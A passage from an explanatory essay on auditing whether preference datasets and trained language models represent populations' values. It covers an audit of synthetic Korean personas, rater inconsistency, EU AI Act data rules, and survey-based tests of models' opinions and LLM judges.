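When Korea's population is divided into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, a random sample of a million people would be about half a point from the population, and a random sample of 1,500, the size of PRISM, would be about 13 points away. A distance of 13 points in a pool of that size would therefore not be evidence of skewed recruitment, and an auditor who found one should use fewer cells or compare the result with simulated random samples.

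### An audit of one million Korean personas

Song and Hong used these measures on Nemotron-Personas-Korea, NVIDIA's collection of a million invented Korean adults. They compared its 204 cells with several official counts of people aged 19 and over. The table gives some of the distances in percentage points.

| Official reference | Distance | After raking |
|---|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
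| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Resident register, October 2024 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 2024 census, everyone living in Korea | 1.42 | – |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Song and Hong convert each distance into the size of a random survey with the same margin of error. A distance of 1.81 points corresponds to about 2,900 people, and 0.56 to about 30,000. The same file can therefore be equivalent to a survey of either size, depending on which official count an auditor picks.

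Part of the difference comes from the date of the register. People aged 70 or over make up 15.2% of the personas. They also made up 15.2% of registered adults in January 2025, but 16.3% by April 2026. In the comparison with the later register, the largest cell error was a 0.15-point shortage of women over 70 in Seoul. An auditor who saw only that comparison might conclude that the generator underrepresents older women in Seoul, when the population had aged between the two dates.

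Over 19 monthly versions of the register, the distance ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points. Raking the personas to each month's totals narrowed the range to 0.67 to 0.94 points, about a fifth as wide, so raking removes most of the dependence on the date.

The result also depends on how the population is defined. The register includes Koreans who live abroad and excludes foreign residents. The closest match, the census of Korean nationals, excludes both groups. A developer who wants to represent everyone living in Korea should use the full census and report 1.42 points. Reporting 0.56 instead would exclude 1.9 million foreign adults, 4.3% of the adults living there, from the target without disclosing it.

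The personas match Korean nationals on these three attributes about as closely as a random draw of a million people would. None of the 204 cells is empty. With five-year age groups, one of 544 cells is empty, and with single years of age, 25 of 2,754 are.

### Combinations that fail

Other combinations fit much worse. Bae checked the ones that the dataset's documentation describes as independent, along with a few others. For each, Bae calculated Cramér's V, which measures how closely two attributes go together, from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). Bae then divided the value among the personas by the value in official data and flagged any ratio below 0.7.

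For field of study and occupation, the ratio is 0.080 / 0.236, or about 0.34. In a Korean survey of recent graduates, 83% of those who had studied education worked in professional jobs, compared with 40% of personas who had studied education. The survey covers young people and the personas cover all ages, but restricting the personas to ages 23 to 26 did not narrow the gap.

For sex and occupation, the ratio is 0.58, below the threshold, but this result depends on how an auditor sorts 2,120 free-text job titles into nine official classes. When Bae reviewed the most important titles by hand, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the threshold. The association between sex and occupation is too weak under either coding, so the size of the gap is more informative than whether the data passes. Bae found a similar pattern in NVIDIA's American personas, where about half of construction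 labourers are women, compared with about 4% in official figures.

The personas fail in a different way on military service. Service is compulsory for Korean men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. Among the personas, only 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, and the share is slightly higher for men in their early thirties. The profile a generator uses to write a young Korean man's views will therefore usually not show that he is a conscript.

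The personas pass some of the procedure's checks. They reproduce the relationship between sex and marital status, and the changes in popular first names from one generation to the next. But all these checks concern who the personas are. Song and Hong call a demographic match necessary but not sufficient, because the answers within each demographic group may still be wrong.

### Do the ratings measure stable values?

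Even if a pool of real people is perfectly representative, their ratings may not express settled values. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Survey researchers call an answer given without a real opinion a non-attitude. People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

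Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

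The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs or the median leaves out raters who had no conflicts, so the 20% figure is safer to use.

Raters who score inconsistently may still have consistent preferences. PRISM participants scored up to four replies side by side, so the same greeting may get 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three better ones. Preference pairs use only the order of the scores within a turn, which can stay the same when the scores change. The test therefore shows that PRISM's raw scores are unstable, but not how many preference pairs would flip if raters judged them again.

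Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 conflicts over identical exchanges by their likely cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to errors such as careless reading, and 1 to a real but unsettled opinion. The cause they assigned depended heavily on the content of the exchange. They count a conflict over a greeting as a non-attitude because there is nothing in a greeting to have an opinion about. On questions about values, they attributed most conflicts to constructed preferences, which may still partly reflect what a person cares about.

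In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and compared 281 pairs of ratings, each pair from one person. About 71% of these pairs were within 15 points of each other, while 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

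### What inconsistency does to representation

Random answers move a group's measured opinion towards the middle. Suppose 30% of a group approves of a response, but members answer at random a fifth of the time. Measured approval is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%. Giving the group more weight does not correct this.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgements make the data too permissive.

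A simpler explanation may be that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and that removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. Strict raters will then tend to look more reliable than people who use the whole scale, so filtering for consistency may remove a more permissive viewpoint. Demographic checks would probably miss this, because age, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model. Until someone tests that, developers should report results with and without the filter.

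A developer can estimate how inconsistent raters are in a new dataset by repeating a small set of items. Some raters can be shown the same pair of responses again after a few days, with the responses in a different order, or with the prompt reworded but its meaning unchanged. These checks won't detect groups that consistently interpret the question differently. If one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently, and an apparent difference in values may only be a difference in how they define the word. Interviewing a few raters from each group about how they understood the task is a better way to detect this.

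### What a dataset should disclose

Outsiders cannot run most of these checks unless the dataset comes with the right records. Song and Hong ask providers to name the source, date and population definition of the official statistics they used, and to explain how they filled the cells. Bae wants a machine-readable list of the attributes a generator treated as independent. The table adds what an auditor would need to check for the other problems described so far.

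| What to disclose | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The target population, and the source, date and definition of its official figures | Whether the comparison is current and counts the right people |
| The raters' instructions, and the rules for rejecting or removing raters | Whether raters represented a public or imitated the designers |
| The number of people and of judgements in each group, including groups with nobody | Which groups rest on a handful of raters, and which are missing |
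| The weights, the method behind them and any cap | How far the weights correct the mix, and at what cost in precision |
| The combinations of attributes that the provider checked or assumed to be independent | Where realistic totals may hide unrealistic people |
| Results for repeated and reworded items | How much of the data is noise |
| For every record, whether a person or a model wrote the prompt, wrote each response and made the choice | Which part of the record expresses a real person's judgement |
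| For every synthetic record, the generator and its version, the instructions, and the persona or survey respondent behind it | Which records share a generator's biases, and how many real people they represent |
| The number of records that each filter removed from each group | Whether quality control discarded a minority's views |

A single label of "synthetic" or "human" would be too crude for datasets such as PLURAL, where the opinions come from people but the text comes from models. Later developers also need the generator's name and version to tell whether they are about to train a model on its own earlier output.

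Full disclosure conflicts with raters' privacy. When Bae combined sex, age band, province, education and occupation, 89,215 of the million Korean personas fell into groups of fewer than five. These personas are invented, but the same details could identify a real rater. A provider can publish totals for each group and let an auditor examine the individual records in confidence.

### The EU's duty of representativeness

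Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires representative data for high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, but this requirement does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires the data that providers use to train, validate and test these systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, where applicable, for the people on whom the system will be used. For a screening tool, those people are the applicants, not the recruiters.

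The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

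Even then, Article 10 will not cover a general-purpose chatbot just because its answers express values. The Act covers the models behind such chatbots in a separate chapter, which has applied since August 2025 and does not include Article 10. If a developer trains a high-risk system on human judgements, the duty to use representative data probably extends to those judgements. Under Recital 67 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), data sets "including the labels" should be sufficiently representative.

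Article 10 gives no number for "sufficiently". Official technical standards may make the term more precise, but by October 2026 only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Providers can't yet look up how far their data may differ from the population or how many cells to use.

The 2026 amendment makes some audits easier. EU law restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and political opinions, which are often the attributes an auditor most needs. A new Article 4a allows providers of any AI system or model to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases, such as those likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. It does not require providers to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. According to the recitals, the permission should apply from the date the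 AI Act begins to apply, so that providers can prepare before Article 10 applies to them.

The conditions are strict. A provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. These terms suit an internal check better than an outside audit. A public dataset that links ratings to raters' religion, as PRISM does, would need another legal basis, such as the raters' explicit consent.

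## Auditing whose values the trained model expresses

A model trained on balanced data can still express unbalanced values. The effect of reweighting can fade during training, and a model can keep the values it learned in pretraining, as the small models trained on data from PRISM raters in four countries seem to have done. An auditor therefore has to test the finished model as well as the data.

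The usual test is to give the model an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's. A careful version has five steps:

1. Choose a survey that supplied none of the training data and that a representative sample of people has answered.
2. Ask each question in several formats, including open-ended requests for advice.
3. Compare the whole distribution of answers with people's, as well as the average.
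4. Repeat the comparison for each cell, such as women over 60.
5. Report how far the results would move with other questions, other respondents or other wording.

Well-known survey questionnaires come with human answers, but their questions may have been in the model's pretraining data. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 224 newly written scenarios. No people have answered these scenarios, though, so they can be used to compare models with each other but not with a population. A compromise is to train on one survey and test on another, as Agarwal and colleagues did for PLURAL, using GLOBE as the test.

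### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out the standard way to compare a model's answers with those of population groups. The researchers built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research polls, and used it to compare nine models with the US public and with 60 groups within it. For each question, they treated the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters as its distribution of opinion.

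Their score uses the Wasserstein distance (WD), the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". The total variation distance would treat the two models as equally wrong. For a set of questions $Q$ with $N_q$ ordered options each, the similarity of distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ is

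$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}\big(D_1(q), D_2(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match. All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any of the models was. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people, while all nine models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. OpenAI had reported almost no raters over 65 for InstructGPT, which fits the poor match with older people, but information about the raters for its commercial models is not public. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

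These models are long out of date, so the method now matters more than the scores, but one finding is still a useful warning. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It matched the most common answer among liberals and moderates but missed the disagreement within both groups.

### Matching the average but not the people

Suppose 48% of a country's people strongly disagree with a statement (1 on a five-point scale), 48% strongly agree (5) and 4% choose the middle (3). The table compares three imaginary models with this population.

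| Model | Average answer (country: 3.0) | Total variation distance | OpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 3.0 | 96 points | 0.52 |
| Always answers 1 | 1.0 | 52 points | 0.50 |
| Answers 1 and 5 equally often | 3.0 | 4 points | 0.98 |

The first model matches the population's average exactly, but only 4% of people give its answer. The error that Agarwal and colleagues calculated against GLOBE compares averages, so it would not detect this mismatch. OpinionQA's score detects it, but barely separates the first model from the second, which gives the same answer as almost half the country. An auditor should publish the distributions as well as a score.

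A model can also match people on every question separately and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. In human surveys, someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured how strongly answers to 143 questions from the World Values Survey correlate. The Mistral model came closest to average American answers when it reasoned before answering and the researcher sampled many conversations. Its averages were about as close to Americans' as those of some Western countries are to each other. But its answers were linked more rigidly than people's, and its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, compared with distances of 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations.

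The result also depended on how Libovický generated Mistral's answers. When the model reasoned in the same way but always produced the most probable next word, its typical distance from the American average rose from about 15% of the scale to 43%. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of conversations and using several measures.

### Changes in wording and order

Survey scores often change when an auditor asks the same thing differently, and a score that changes this way means little. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering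 the options could therefore make a model seem to move from one country's outlook to another's.

An audit's results also depend on the answer options it offers. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues included a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, but a ranking of countries appeared when they removed that option.

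The order of the answer options seems to affect models' answers much more than the wording of the prompt does. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked models from four families many versions of the same opinion questions and counted how often each model gave its most common answer. The share was 93% when they swapped in synonyms, 89% when they paraphrased the instructions, and 33% when they reordered the options. Reordering also lowered the share on factual questions, to 49%. That is surprisingly low for questions with one right answer, so part of the drop may come from how the researchers matched answers across orders.

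Averaging results over every option order, the obvious remedy, can create a false match. Suppose a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and a model always picks whichever option comes first. Averaging over both orders gives 50% yes, which matches the country perfectly even though the model has no consistent answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that correcting for order and labels pushes models' answers towards an even spread. Auditors should therefore also report how often a model's choice changes when the options are swapped.

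Pairs of opposite statements provide a similar check. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite. In a study by Meyer and colleagues that Didenko and colleagues cite, the correlation between people's agreement with the two statements was between −0.69 and −0.82. Among 56 language models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite.

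Didenko and colleagues' own results are more encouraging, but they concern rankings. They gave 20 models scenarios that pit secular against religious values, or personal freedom against obedience. Each model took four roles: advising, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf and judging someone else's behaviour. The models' rankings agreed more than chance would predict across roles, topics, two languages and two levels of randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but some models in the middle of the rankings moved by 9 to 14 places.

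An audit of representation needs the level of secular or freedom-oriented choices as well as the ranking, and this level changed with the models' role. Averaged over the models, it was 57% when they acted as agents and 80% when they judged other people. If the true figure for a country were 70%, the models would look too traditional as agents and too liberal when judging others. The options also appeared in a fixed order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that could be classified automatically, the secular or freedom-oriented option came second, so a model that favoured second options would have scored highly.

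### Open-ended answers

People usually ask a chatbot for advice without giving it a list of options. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of a question changes the values a model expresses. They presented 5,144 situations to open-weight models, which rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own answers. They then ranked ten basic values, such as security and tradition, by how strongly each model expressed them in each format. Among the 17 model set-ups with complete results, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices but only 0.43 between ratings and written answers.

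Some of that drop may come from the software that inferred values from the free text. Chetvergov and colleagues compared five such tools on the same answers. One tool detected a value in 53% of the answers, while the other four did so in 96% or 97%.

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured models' values from the probability of an option's letter, the probability of the full answer, and the text the model wrote. The results of all three methods varied with the style of the prompt and the order of the options. The measured values also correlated only weakly with how the models rated concrete actions, such as taking in a spouse's elderly parents. According to *Survey Response Generation* (2025), earlier research found that a model's most likely first token often doesn't match its open-ended answer, which is a problem for OpinionQA's method.

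For a chatbot, the open-ended results should count most because they are closest to what users receive. Multiple-choice questions are still useful for comparing distributions, as long as the auditor varies the format. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the test in advance, which stops researchers from trying several formats and publishing only the most flattering result.

### Cells and margins of error

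A model can match a country's overall preferences and still match some of its people poorly. If 40% of younger people and 80% of older people prefer the family-duty response, and the two groups are the same size, a model that recommends it 60% of the time matches the country exactly but is 20 points off for each group. No single distribution can match two groups that disagree, so the auditor should report the gap for each and leave the developer to decide whether the model should adapt to its user.

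When a model answers on behalf of particular groups, it may represent some better than others. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models as simulated survey respondents. The typical gap in score between age groups was about as large as the full width of the confidence interval for the overall score, and the gap between education levels was almost 50% larger.

The margin of error should be based mainly on the number of different questions, since repeating a question adds little information. Didenko and colleagues gave each model every scenario at least 30 times at the lowest randomness setting and got between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers per model. The repeats were so alike that these were typically worth about 227 independent answers, and counting them all as independent would make the margin of error about 5.5 times too small. Answers can also depend on the language of the questionnaire.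 In *Plausible but Not Valid*, changing the language shifted the average answers about five times as much as rerunning the questionnaire.

Consistency also does not show that a model resembles people. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human security experts and found that each model agreed more with itself across runs than with the experts.

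### How much of the variation between countries training captures

Agarwal and colleagues also compared their five country models with each other. For every pair of countries, they averaged the absolute differences between the two GLOBE profiles, then did the same for the two models. The countries' profiles were 0.494 points apart on average and the DPO models' only 0.089, or 18% as far. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred responses and ignores the rejected ones, the models were 23% as far apart as the countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

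The same data produced more variation under a different method, so the training data is not the only bottleneck. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that current post-training methods compress the diversity in the data. But all five models began as the same Llama model, so training had to create the variation. DPO penalises moving away from that starting point, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters for a single pass. Since a second pass of supervised fine-tuning increased the variation, a second pass of DPO might too. More variation isn't necessarily more accurate, because models can move apart in the wrong directions.

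These figures measure differences between countries. Each model answered each dilemma once, using its most probable words, so the test can't show whether the Indian model reflects disagreements among Indians. An auditor could find out by sampling many answers to each dilemma. Models seem likely to lose some of the disagreement within a country, given how text-davinci-003 behaved. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also cites a finding by Sorensen and colleagues that standard alignment training narrows the distribution of a model's answers.

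### Who judges the answers

Open-ended answers need a judge, and the judge may have the same biases as the model that wrote the training data. PLURAL used GPT-5 Mini both to help write the training data and to judge the trained model's answers. If GPT-5 Mini stereotypes Indian values as deferential, it could write that stereotype into the data and later score the trained model higher for repeating it.

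Agarwal and colleagues checked the judge by having GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2 score 500 of the same answers. Agreement was at least 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But DeepSeek-v3.2 had also written some of the data, and GPT-5.2 comes from the same developer as GPT-5 Mini, so shared biases could have raised the agreement. The researchers did not compare the scores with human ratings, because earlier work had validated the judging instructions.

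In the sortition study, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and ranked the answers. Its repeated rankings had an average correlation of 0.776, which Sana and colleagues present as evidence of reliability. The correlation shows that GPT-5.2 is consistent, but not that Americans would rank the answers the same way. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's biases can carry over into the results and call for human judging in future work.

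Models may also favour their own writing. Chetvergov and colleagues showed models their earlier answers beside alternatives that someone else had written. In all 17 set-ups that met the study's reporting standards, the models preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the alternative) to 1 (always their own). This doesn't prove bias, because the models' own answers may have been better, but it is a good reason not to use a judge that helped to write the training data.

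An auditor can choose a judge from a developer that had no part in the data, then check whether a second judge changes the result. People should also score a sample. When Chetvergov and colleagues had three people label each of 200 answers, the tool that agreed best with the majority was not the one they had chosen in advance as their main measure.

Using human evaluators reintroduces the original recruitment problem. Of PLURAL's 75 Brazilian evaluators, 57 were men, 67 were under 40 and none was 60 or over. The Japanese group was more balanced by age, with 6 of 33 aged 60 or over. Weighting could partly correct the shortage of women in the Brazilian group, but it can't represent people aged 60 or over because the group included none.

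Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem by asking evaluators which answer was more typical of their country rather than which they preferred. One Japanese evaluator wrote that the country emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Evaluators can still be wrong about their compatriots, especially those of another generation. The dataset described in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) records each participant's own answers to 45 questions and the answers they would expect from most people in their culture. An auditor could check for such errors by collecting both kinds of answer on questions from a representative survey. If evaluators expect most people to reject a view that 60% of the country holds, their judgements of what is typical need correcting.

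### When closer representation means unequal treatment

PLURAL's training brought the models closer to their countries on seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions, but hardly at all on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety training may be the reason, since matching some countries more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. There may be other causes, because the match on humane orientation, which covers traits such as kindness and generosity, got worse without any obvious conflict with safety training. Repeating the training on a model without safety training would help show whether it is the cause.

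If the explanation is right, an auditor has to decide whether the remaining gap is a fault. The argument for closing it is that a developer who removes objectionable views and still calls the model representative misleads people about whose values it expresses. The reasoning for removing those views could also justify removing any view unpopular among the developer's own staff. Agarwal and colleagues kept such views in PLURAL to avoid imposing their own values.

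The argument against matching a population's views is that a common view isn't necessarily a good guide to action. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of matching racist views, and warn against blindly optimising for OpinionQA as a benchmark. If a model advises employers based on the view that men have more right to a job than women, it may lead them to reject women, which a survey answer doesn't do. The women affected may also disagree with the majority. If 70% of men and 40% of women held this view, about 55% of the country would hold it, and a model that followed the majority would side against most women.

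An auditor can't settle this dispute by measurement, but can report the gap separately, broken down by sex, and record whether the developer left it there on purpose. Averaging the gap with the other dimensions creates a bad incentive, because a developer who cared only about the combined score could gain a lot by teaching the model to favour men. Closing a gap of 1.8 points on one of nine dimensions would reduce the average error by 0.2 points, more than half of the total improvement that PLURAL achieved for India.

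The auditor should also test separately whether the model can describe a view and whether it acts on that view. A model might correctly report that most people in a country would give men priority for scarce jobs, yet give a user's son and daughter the same career advice. Someone who wants the model to mirror the country would consider that advice a failure, while someone who puts equal treatment first would approve of it. Reporting the two results separately lets each judge the model by their own standard.
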